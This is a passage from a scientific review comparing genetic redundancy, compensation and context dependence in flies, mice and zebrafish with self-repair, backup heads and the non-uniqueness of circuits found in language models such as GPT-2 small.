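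One can test this by removing the spare capacity first. Mice with a single working copy of *Gli3* had five digits with a split thumb. They had six digits when that copy also lacked either of two enhancers, and seven when it lacked both. The direct evidence that the enhancers' effects add up is weaker, because nine of the ten single deletions caused no significant change in the expression of the nearby gene. Either the changes were too small to detect, or the enhancers overlap in a more complicated way.

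Scoring a model by accuracy creates a similar threshold. If a knockout cuts the logit difference from 3.5 to 1, the model still gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, so its accuracy on that prompt doesn't change. The logit difference does show the loss, which is another reason to prefer it, but it can't show a contribution that other parts of the model have made up for.

### Mutants that switch on related genes

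Fish geneticists encountered compensation when two ways of disabling a gene gave different results. They can change the DNA to produce a mutant, or knock down the gene by injecting the embryo with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that blocks the gene's RNA without changing the DNA. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, review many cases in which the two methods give different results, often with the knockdown causing a defect that the mutant doesn't have.

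Morpholinos sometimes harm embryos in unintended ways, so Rossi and colleagues (2015) tested whether this explained the results for *egfl7*, a gene involved in blood vessel growth. Knockdowns had severe vascular defects, while most mutants looked normal. If toxicity alone caused the defects, the morpholino should have harmed the mutants too, but they were less sensitive to it than normal fish. The mutants, but not the knockdowns, had increased expression of related genes called emilins, and supplying an emilin to the knockdowns reduced their defects.

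In later work from the same laboratory, El-Brolosy and colleagues (2019) found that, in zebrafish and in mouse cells, the breakdown of faulty RNA from the mutated gene made related genes more active. Mutations that prevented the gene from producing any RNA did not trigger this response, and fish with those mutations had more severe defects. A protein can therefore seem more or less important depending on which mutation is used to eliminate it.

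The response also depends on conditions. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* describes cases in which it was present in older fish but absent in younger mutants. Having a related gene doesn't guarantee a response either. Zebrafish that lack *smyd1b* have a muscle defect that extra *smyd1a* can cure, but the mutants don't raise *smyd1a* themselves. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* classifies this as redundancy without compensation. By the stricter definition it is barely redundancy, because *smyd1a* at its normal level does the same kind of work as *smyd1b* but not enough to prevent the defect.

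### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and self-repair

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small meet the test for compensation, because they contribute more to the correct name after the name movers are removed.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern outside IOI and named it after the monster that grows new heads. They removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts and compared two measures of a layer's importance: how much its output adds directly to the answer's logit, and how far that logit falls when the layer is removed. The two measures often differed because a later attention layer compensated for part of the drop. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less after the removal.

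The gap between the two measures gives a definition of self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{actual fall in the logit}$$

If a head adds 2 to the answer's logit but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.5, the rest of the model has compensated for 1.5, or 75% of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text from the models' training data instead of a narrow task. Self-repair appeared across families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied a great deal from prompt to prompt. On some prompts the model overcorrected and produced a higher logit than before. The 5% loss in IOI is therefore a poor guide to self-repair in general. It comes from one task, and from knocking out three heads that do similar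 work.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) objects that backup heads make redundancy look like an exception triggered by ablation, whereas a model may have several working circuits for a task even before ablation. This would be ordinary redundancy, in which no part needs to change its behaviour after another is removed.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, greatly extended the double-removal test, although with individual neurons and a different kind of intervention. Each question had two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, to see if the model would answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one.

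Across three small models, changing the full group of neurons made the model prefer the wrong answer on 28 of 32 questions. On 17 of those 28, changing either of two subsets with no neuron in common was enough. These subsets are redundant only in their power to disrupt the answer. If changing either one is enough to lose "Scar", then "Scar" depends on both. With a pair that was redundant in producing "Scar", changing only one would leave the answer intact.

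The model's initial margin in favor of the right answer probably explains much of the result. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, so when this margin is small, many small groups of neurons can change the answer. Separate subsets existed on 13 of the 15 questions with an initial margin below 4 logits, but on only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, and so treats this comparison as exploratory.

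### Why an undamaged network would have backups

Evolution can explain redundancy in cells. Flies develop in hot and cold weather and carry harmful mutations, so selection can favour an extra enhancer. Most language models never lose an attention head during training, so training should not favour a part whose only use is to replace a missing one.

One suggested explanation for GPT-2's backup heads is dropout, a training method that randomly sets some activations to zero so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, but McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without it, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

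Part of the repair needs no backup at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a measure of its overall size, a step called layer normalisation. If the components contribute $c_1, c_2, \dots$ to the logit difference before this step and the size is $\sigma$, then

$$\text{logit difference} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots}{\sigma}$$

Suppose one head contributes 4, everything else contributes 6, and $\sigma = 2$. The logit difference is 5, and the head's direct effect is 2. If $\sigma$ stayed at 2, removing the head would leave 3. But removing it also shrinks the residual stream, so $\sigma$ might fall to 1.8, which gives 6/1.8, or about 3.3. This rescaling restores a sixth of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda found that it could restore up to 30%.

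Suppression can also produce repair as a by-product. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that the negative name mover head 10.7 behaves in ordinary text much as it does in IOI, suppressing a word that has already appeared when earlier parts of the model predict it. If a researcher removes the heads that made the prediction, 10.7 has less to suppress.

Suppose two heads add 3 and 1 to the correct name's logit, and a suppressing head then subtracts half the total, leaving 2. If the first head is removed, the total is 1, the suppressing head subtracts 0.5, and 0.5 remains. The logit falls by 1.5 instead of 3, so half of the removed head's direct effect has been "repaired", although no other component has taken over its function. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of self-repair in IOI to this mechanism. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of MLP neurons that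 behave similarly, and called the effect anti-erasure.

These two mechanisms do not explain why some heads actively supply the name once the name movers have been removed. Rushing and Nanda speculate that this behaviour may come from iterative inference, in which each layer nudges the model's current prediction towards a better one. A later layer would then have more to correct when it receives a poor prediction, whether the prediction is poor because the prompt is hard or because a researcher has removed a head.

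Barolo describes a proposal that enhancers sometimes fail under ordinary conditions, leaving a cell with too little of a gene's product. If each of two enhancers fails in 3% of cells, and the failures are independent, both fail in only 0.09% of cells. On this account, the second enhancer is useful because the first is unreliable, even if no fly ever loses an enhancer altogether. Attention heads may also fail on some prompts, and training would then reward a later head that compensates. If that is right, backup heads should be active on natural text where the name movers perform badly, which researchers could check without ablating anything.

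The parallel with zebrafish is weaker. In the fish, the damaged gene produces faulty RNA, and the breakdown of that RNA changes which genes the cell uses. An ablated network has no such trigger, and its weights stay the same. A backup head applies its usual function to a changed input. Both cases fit the definition of compensation, but only the fish have a mechanism that responds to the damage itself.

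### Judging a part by its removal

In both fields, a part can matter even if removing it changes little. A single removal measures what the part adds when everything else is in place and able to respond, not what it does in the intact system or what it would add if another part were missing. Removing O3 has a two- or threefold effect when everything else is in place, and at least a 24-fold effect when another part is missing.

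Someone who screened Osterwalder and colleagues' ten enhancers by deleting one at a time, and looked only at the limbs, would have discarded all of them. Ablating one attention head at a time can miss important heads in the same way. Testing pairs helps, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Biologists can get by with fewer tests by weakening the whole system first, as with the mice that had one copy of *Gli3*. The equivalent for a language model would be to use prompts that it only just gets right.

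Interpretability researchers can use path patching to hold the other heads fixed, which keeps them from compensating. Biologists can rarely intervene so precisely. Chloramphenicol came close for the lac operon, but it stopped the cells from making any protein, not only permease.

A large effect does not always mean that a part has an important role, either. In a separate experiment, Yavuz gave a small model questions about capital cities and set 12 selected neurons to zero. The model's margin for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons their values from *other* capital questions, the margin hardly changed. Their activations were almost the same whichever country the question was about. The model needed these nearly constant activations to answer well, but the experiment gave no evidence that they carried information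 about the particular capital.

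## Whether a behaviour has one circuit

When several parts of a network can do the same job, two researchers looking for the circuit behind a behaviour may find different circuits that both pass the usual tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observations allow only one value for it. Likewise, an explanation of a neural network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests in use, so identifiability depends on the tests as well as the network.

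### Two copies of one input

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a very small network for which the usual test can't single out one circuit. (The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond.) The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either node is 1, so $Y$ always equals $X$.

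The four candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, both nodes, and neither. To test a circuit's faithfulness, a researcher sets every node outside it to 0 and compares the output with that of the full network. With A alone, B is 0 and $Y$ still equals $X$, so the circuit gets a perfect score. B alone and both nodes together also get perfect scores, while the empty circuit fails.

Asking for the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Swapping the labels A and B doesn't change the network, so any rule that treats the nodes alike must rate the two circuits equally. A researcher who reports {A} has made an arbitrary choice, because the test supports only the claim that either node alone is enough.

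To get further, the researcher can intervene on one node at a time and compare the result with what each circuit predicts.

| Intervention | Output of full network | Prediction of {A} | Prediction of {B} | Prediction of {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | $X$ (wrong) | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | $X$ (wrong) | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | $X$ | 0 (wrong) | $X$ | $X$ |
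| Set B to 0 | $X$ | $X$ | 0 (wrong) | $X$ |

The circuit {B} leaves A out, so it predicts that setting A to 1 will make no difference, which is wrong whenever $X$ is 0. Only {A, B} is right in every row. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the argument by setting nodes to 1, but the knockouts in the last two rows also support it. They are a small version of Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model.

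If some circuit predicts everything correctly, adding interventions can only shrink the set of circuits that pass. A better experiment can therefore distinguish between equally small circuits, which a preference for small circuits can't do. It is obvious where to intervene in this network, but in a large one, some paths may matter only for certain inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

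### Networks small enough to check completely

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in trained networks. They used very small networks and simple logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of their XOR networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which was small enough for them to list and test every candidate circuit.

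They tried two common strategies. One is to find a circuit first and then work out what its neurons compute. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that implement it, using interchange interventions, which are activation patches that should change the output as the algorithm predicts.

Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Many circuits computed XOR without error, and Méloux and colleagues could interpret the same circuit as several different arrangements of logic gates. With the second strategy, they tried only two algorithms for XOR, and the network passed the interchange test perfectly for each one in several places.

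These results include a more serious ambiguity than the tie between {A} and {B}. Those two circuits have different structures, meaning they contain different parts, but they share a mechanism, because both just copy the input. Two algorithms for XOR are different mechanisms, because they compute different things on the way to the same output. For example, one could work out whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and then combine the answers. Another could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

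Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not always be necessary, for instance if the aim is only to predict or control the network. Their experiments also can't show how common non-unique explanations are in language models, where nobody can list all the candidates.

### Two subgraphs for one task in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues argue that a model may have several working circuits before any ablation. They searched for such circuits in GPT-2, with IOI as their main example. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, and they built subgraphs out of individual connections and set all the others to zero.

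Their search gives each connection $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$. A function $\sigma$ converts this number to a value between 0 and 1, which is roughly the chance of keeping the connection. The search then adjusts the numbers to favour subgraphs that do the task, use few connections, and break the task when removed from the model. Once it has found one subgraph, $R$, they run it again with a penalty for overlap:

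$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

$|E|$ is the total number of connections. The penalty grows with every connection from $R$ that the second search tends to keep, and connections outside $R$ add nothing to it. If a connection in $R$ and one outside it would work equally well, the search will select the one outside.

This produced two subgraphs, one with 1,158 connections and one with 1,289. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appeared in at least one of them. That is about twice the overlap expected by chance, since two random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of subgraphs overlapped by 5 to 11%. When Chen and colleagues ran the IOI search 20 times, only 11 connections appeared in every subgraph.

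They concluded that the task has no single circuit, and that the alternatives are already present and active when the model runs normally.

### What a search can construct

The second part of that conclusion is open to objection. GPT-2 contains an astronomical number of subgraphs, so a search for one that passes a test while avoiding the known solution might assemble it from parts that do something else in the intact model.

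Chen and colleagues' theory strengthens this objection. They argue that low-overlap circuits must exist because there are so many subgraphs. For example, 20 connections have 1,048,576 subsets, so if a test can distinguish only 1,000 outcomes, more than a thousand subsets must produce the same outcome. But a counting argument applies whether or not the model uses the subgraphs, and it shows only that some subgraphs will agree with each other. In their proof, Chen and colleagues assume that these subgraphs stay close to the full model.

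Searches can find different circuits even without the overlap penalty. When it was removed, two searches with different random starting points found IOI subgraphs that overlapped by 18.5%, and both subgraphs scored 100%. ACDC, which uses no such penalty, also gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it examined the heads within a layer. These results show that the searches have many solutions, but not that the model uses all of them.

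The removal test is more informative because if the two subgraphs were redundant, like A and B, the model should still do the task after losing one. But when Chen and colleagues removed the first subgraph, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give. The model still had 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 connections, and that subgraph scored 100% on its own. It either needs the 96 connections it shares with the first or works only when the rest of the model is switched off. Neither fits the idea of two separate circuits that each support the task in normal operation. The low score is partly a result of the search, which favours subgraphs whose removal breaks the task, but it is still the opposite of what we would expect if the subgraphs were redundant.

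The 11 connections shared by all the IOI subgraphs scored over 90% by themselves. Among them, Chen and colleagues found a chain of three that scored 86.7%. The chain runs from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output.

Head 10.7 is surprising to find there because it is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right name in the intact model. The wiring suggests how it could give the right answer in isolation. The chain provides the information that the head copies, but not the queries and keys that direct its attention. Without them, the head should attend equally to every position and lower each name's logit once for each time the name appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "John" ends up with the lower logit.

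This explanation is an inference from the wiring and from earlier studies of the head, but it is easy to check. If it is correct, the chain should do no better than chance when both names appear twice, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the full model still preferred the right name 77% of the time. The search would also have built a solution that the model does not normally use, because in the intact model head 10.7 attends mainly to "Mary". The solution passes because the test requires only that "Mary" rank above "John".

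Chen and colleagues use the three-connection chain to argue that no connection is indispensable. When they removed any one of the three from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The loss of the chain does not easily explain this drop, because removing one connection already breaks the chain.

They also barred the search from using any of the three connections. It then found no subgraph that scored above 80% on the whole task, though it succeeded when they split the prompts by whether the right name came first or second. Each half is an easier task than IOI. If the right name always comes first, a circuit can copy the first name without detecting which name is repeated. Success on the two halves therefore doesn't show that the model has another way to do IOI.

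Another check would be to run the same search on a network with random weights, a control that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for interpretability methods in general. In the paper's example, simple classifiers used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. They beat guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those for a BERT with random weights. If a search could also find subgraphs that score 100% on IOI in a random network, we could learn little about GPT-2 from that score.

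### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* directly tests whether circuits with different structures have different mechanisms. (It shares an author, Jingcheng Niu, with the paper by Chen and colleagues.) The task is to continue a repeated sequence: after "A B C D … A B C", the model should answer "D". The researchers used words in place of the letters and varied how common those words were in the training data, with four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them. They tested five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Running ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each model produced 75 circuits.

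The circuits differed a good deal. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two from different bands by 36.6%. The gap is small, but it was statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were consistently bigger. Someone who compared only the diagrams could conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

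Tests of what the circuits do, however, suggested that they work in much the same way across bands. When the researchers added the connections found in only one band to those found in all five conditions, accuracy on the other bands improved 81 to 97% as much as accuracy on that band. They also inserted activations from a run on one band into a run on another. In the models above 70M parameters, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both runs were on the same band.

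A shared core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in models above 70M parameters. Connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14 to 71%, with the lowest figure in the largest model. This can happen when a model has more connections than it needs at some step. Suppose that any two of the connections p, q and r are enough. Three searches might keep p and q, q and r, and p and r. No connection is in all three circuits, but each is in two of them, so keeping the connections found in most of the circuits recovers the whole step. The researchers compare this to degeneracy in biology.

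A failure to find different mechanisms is informative only if the tests could have found them. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks.

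The researchers then ran their usual tests on these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and worked almost perfectly on each other's test data. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that use different kinds of component, though two that ran through the same heads might be harder to tell apart.

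A smaller repeat of the study used sentences in which the model had to choose between "is" and "are". The connections that appeared in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But the circuits for rarer words were not consistently bigger, so the link between rarity and circuit size in the first study may be specific to copying.

The study also found that scores depend heavily on which connections count as part of a circuit. A strict method keeps only the connections that the search selected. A looser method, which the researchers call standard in most circuit work, keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. In the largest model, the connections found in all five conditions scored about 12% by the strict method and about 97% by the looser one. The looser method would therefore have made this shared core look almost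 complete when it was missing most of what it needed. The gap between the two methods was 85 points in the largest model and 22 points in the smallest.

Counting components instead of connections also changes how similar two circuits look. The two IOI subgraphs that Chen and colleagues found shared 64% of their components but only 4.1% of their connections. Each subgraph used about 70% of all the components, though, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%, so the subgraphs aren't much more alike than the 4.1% suggests.

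### Circuits that fail on different sentences

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) returned to IOI in GPT-2 small to ask whether two competent analysts would submit the same explanation if they used the same software with different but defensible settings.

Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44% in the late ones. Differences in circuit size caused some of this disagreement. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs placed the behaviour in different locations, compared with 38% for random subgraphs. The circuits therefore gave some information about where the behaviour is,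 but not enough for two analysts to rely on getting the same answer.

Mahale then checked whether these circuits were interchangeable, as the circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* appeared to be. Two circuits that do the same thing should succeed and fail on the same prompts. On average, pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, counting both shared successes and shared failures. Some of that agreement is due to chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

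$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so Mahale concluded that they were not interchangeable.

However, many of these circuits were too inaccurate to support that conclusion. A third of them had only ten connections, and the smallest were right about half the time. Chance-level agreement between such circuits doesn't show that they work by different mechanisms, since two tossed coins also agree only at chance level. The larger circuits are better evidence, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95%.

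At such high accuracy, though, kappa depends on a small number of errors. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of prompts. The highest agreement at any size was 92%.

The same calculation suggests that the two studies conflict less than they seem to. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits in the models above 70M parameters had an average accuracy of 88 to 96%, depending on the model, and pairs of them agreed on 78 to 93% of examples. If their errors were unrelated, circuits this accurate would agree on about 79 to 92% of examples. So the copying circuits' errors may also be largely unrelated, even though the circuits have similar average accuracy and work across frequency bands.

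Two circuits found by different searches can make unrelated errors even if the model uses a single mechanism. Each search may have left out a different connection, and those connections may matter for different sentences. But someone who needs to know why the model gave a particular answer can't treat the two circuits as equivalent.

### How many neurons it takes to change an answer

Yavuz's study of 12-neuron groups shows how much a claim of uniqueness can depend on the threshold for success. On the question whose answer is "Scar", the smallest subset that made the model rank "Simba" above "Scar" had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. On other questions, a single neuron was sometimes enough. These sizes depend partly on the model's initial margin in favour of the right answer.

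Different subsets could also overlap, so they were not always real alternatives. In one model, Yavuz took four subsets of four neurons each for the Scar question and let the model write out its answer with each one. The answer was "Simba" every time, but all four subsets shared the same two neurons.

The groups were at least specific to their questions. Their pattern of effects stayed nearly the same when Yavuz reworded a question. On their own question, they typically shifted the model's preference by 1.5 to 1.9 times the amount needed to reach a tie, but on other questions by only 0.1 to 0.2 times that amount. These results cover only the 12 neurons Yavuz selected for each question, and there might be more alternatives, or better ones, among the other neurons.

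### Why the results differ

All of these studies found that more than one structure can pass a test, but their findings conflict on whether those structures have different mechanisms. The three studies of whole circuits differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Chen and colleagues | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | IOI | Copying a repeated sequence | IOI |
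| Removed connections carry | Zeros | Values from an altered prompt | Depends on the settings |
| Search tries to preserve | The right choice between two names | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | Depends on the settings |
| Source of variety | Overlap penalty, random starts | Word frequency, repeated runs | Analysts' choices |
| Evidence about mechanism | Each subgraph works alone | Circuits and activations work across conditions | Circuits fail on different prompts |

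Much of the difference probably comes from what the search has to preserve. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of another search method on IOI. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34% when the method had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but by 6% when it only had to rank the right name above the wrong one. As with nodes A and B, a more demanding test ruled out more alternatives.

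Setting removed connections to zero can also change which circuits work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports copying circuits that worked well when the removed connections carried values from an altered prompt. When those connections were set to zero instead, accuracy in the three largest models fell to near chance. Conversely, a subgraph that works with the rest of the model set to zero may fail when the rest is running.

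The tasks may also differ. Copying a repeated sequence may need only one mechanism, while IOI involves several kinds of head, including backups. In that case, evidence for a single copying mechanism would not show how many mechanisms GPT-2 has for IOI.

Researchers could test this by applying the method from the two-node example to the two subgraphs Chen and colleagues found. They would change one connection at a time in the full model and see which subgraph predicted the result. If each subgraph correctly predicted the effects of changing its own connections but not the other's, the model would be using both. If one failed even on its own connections, the search probably constructed a solution the model does not use.

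## How circuits change with inputs and conditions

The *shavenbaby* enhancers mattered little at 25°C but a great deal at 17°C and 32°C. This is an example of context dependence, in which what a part or circuit does varies with the inputs, the conditions or the rest of the system. Two other phenomena can be mistaken for context dependence.

One reason a circuit's score can vary between sets of prompts is sampling noise. If a researcher draws two samples of 200 prompts from the same source, the same circuit will score slightly differently on each. A difference between two kinds of prompt has to be larger than that to suggest that the kind of prompt matters.

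The other is a badly designed task, whose prompts differ in a way the researcher did not intend. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* found an example in IOI. GPT-2 small failed 93.3% of the prompts in which someone handed over "the keys", but only 7.5% of the prompts with the seven other objects. The overall accuracy of 79.7% describes neither group. The study scored the first word the model produced, so a completion such as "gave the keys to the driver" would count as a failure even if the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one. If that happened, the low score reflects the choice of object and the scoring, and the circuit that chooses between the names may have worked as usual.

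### The stripe 2 enhancer

A fruit fly embryo needs the gene *even-skipped*, or *eve*, to divide its body into segments. It switches the gene on in seven stripes early in development, and the enhancer for the second stripe is one of the best-studied pieces of DNA in any animal. The review *Transcriptional enhancers and their communication with gene promoters* gives the usual explanation. The activators Bicoid and Hunchback are present towards the front of the embryo, and the repressors Giant and Krüppel on either side of the stripe. The enhancer binds all four, so it is active only in a band two or three cells wide, where the activators are present without the repressors. Fischer, Au and colleagues (2025) call this a "standard textbook example" in *Compensatory action of different types of cis-regulatory elements buffers the striped expression*.

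Biologists define such an enhancer as the smallest piece of DNA sufficient to produce the right pattern when they put it in front of an unrelated gene. For stripe 2, that piece is 480 base pairs long and has 12 strong binding sites, six for activators and six for repressors. More sites for Hunchback and Krüppel lie just outside it. Most of these are as conserved across fly species as many of the sites inside, which suggests that they have a function.

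In *Consequences of Eukaryotic Enhancer Architecture for Gene Expression Dynamics, Development, and Fitness* (2011), Ludwig, Kittler and colleagues tested whether flies can survive with only the minimal piece of the enhancer. They replaced the flies' own *eve* with a copy of the whole gene and its surrounding DNA, and in some strains they left out the 244 base pairs flanking the minimal piece. Flies with two copies of the shortened version were fertile and survived about as well as flies with the full enhancer. With only one copy, fewer than 5% of the expected number reached adulthood, compared with about 30% for one copy of the full version. Embryos with only the minimal piece also varied more in where the stripe formed and coped less well with changes in temperature.

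Other work suggests that the surrounding DNA increases transcription and makes expression less sensitive to mutations. In a correction to their earlier paper, Barr and Reinitz (2018) report that adding 218 base pairs to the minimal piece raised the rate of transcription fivefold. The modelling study *An in silico analysis of robust but fragile gene regulation* found about 26 positions in the minimal piece where a change would noticeably alter expression, but only 12 in the whole *eve* region, which is far longer. *A Mutation in the Drosophila melanogaster eve Stripe 2 Minimal Enhancer* found that the flanking DNA buffers the effect of a mutation inside the minimal piece. Biologists had worked out what the binding sites do by mutating them in the minimal piece alone, so anyone relying on those experiments may overestimate the effect of the same mutation in a fly.

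Fischer and colleagues removed the stripe 2 enhancer from the genome. The second stripe was missing early on but later recovered enough to control the genes that depend on it.

| Experiment | Expected if the minimal piece is a self-contained module | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the flanking DNA, two copies of the gene | No effect | Survival about normal |
| Remove the flanking DNA, one copy of the gene | No extra harm | Under 5% survive instead of about 30% |
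| Remove the stripe 2 enhancer | No second stripe, and defective segments | The stripe recovers, and the flies are viable and fertile |

The flies in the last row still survived less often than normal ones, especially under temperature or genetic stress. Fischer and colleagues attribute the recovery to another enhancer, which acts later and controls all seven stripes at once. They call this compensation, but by the definitions used here it is closer to degeneracy, because the later enhancer responds to different proteins and is active in normal embryos too.

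Their result conflicts with an older one. Ludwig and colleagues describe a strain without the 480 base pairs as lethal. That strain had an unrelated gene, *white*, in place of the missing DNA, and the insertion itself may have been harmful.

The textbook explanation of where the stripe forms still holds, but it is misleading when used to predict what will happen to a fly that loses the enhancer or the DNA around it.

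### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

Interpretability researchers can vary the prompts much as biologists vary the temperature. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for four tasks: IOI, addition, the continuation of repeated sequences, and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt states which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in one of them. (Daking Rai also led the 2024 review that the first section drew on.)

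They wrote 32 variants of these tasks. Some changed the difficulty, for example by adding a third person to an IOI sentence. Others changed the wording or the order of the names, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". For each variant, they searched for a circuit with EAP-IG, a fast method that estimates the effect of patching each connection, and kept the top 5% of connections. They then tested each circuit on other variants of the same task, in GPT-2 small and two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

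If $C_i$ is the circuit found on variant $i$ and $D_j$ is the set of test prompts for variant $j$, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $f$ is faithfulness. The shortfall compares the borrowed circuit with the one found on the target prompts, so a variant that is hard for every circuit doesn't count against the borrowed one. To allow for noise, Rai and colleagues repeatedly drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts and recorded how far apart the same circuit scored on them. In 95% of draws, the difference was below a level that they call the noise floor, typically 5.6 percentage points. A circuit fails to transfer if its shortfall is larger than the noise floors of both variants.

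| Task | Pairs tested | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. But three quarters of all the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

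The one-way transfers are the largest group and the hardest to interpret. In one set of variants, the prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks about a different position each time. On prompts about the eighth object, Qwen's eighth-object circuit scored 0.93, while its first-object circuit scored only 0.27. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results put that at 0.80.) The eighth-object circuit scored 1.22 on prompts about the first object, which counts as a successful transfer because only shortfalls count as failures. So the first-object circuit lacks something needed for the eighth position, but the eighth-object circuit seems to have whatever is needed for the first. The model may have two mechanisms that partly overlap, or one mechanism that the search recovered less completely from the easier prompts.

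Some one-way failures probably reflect the search more than the model. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for IOI prompts with an extra filler sentence scored poorly on both its own prompts (0.56) and plain ones (0.55). The pair still counts as a one-way failure because the circuit for plain prompts scored 0.73 on those prompts.

The seven pairs in which each circuit failed on the other's prompts are better evidence of different mechanisms. Three of them, one in each model, paired the IOI circuit for names with the one for "Person X". The fourth IOI pair, in Llama, compared three-person sentences with sentences containing filler. The three entity binding pairs all involved the eighth position. Some of the failures were slight. One circuit scored 0.92 on prompts where the circuit for those prompts scored 0.98, a gap of about 6 points against a noise floor of 5.3.

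Researchers' ideas of what counts as the same task poorly predict which circuits transfer, so it doesn't help much to object that completing "Person" with "Y" is a different task from completing a sentence with "Mary". In the passive version of IOI, the sentence ends "John was given a drink by", so the missing person gives the drink instead of receiving it. Yet in Llama, the circuit for this version and the circuit for active sentences with the indirect object first transferred both ways.

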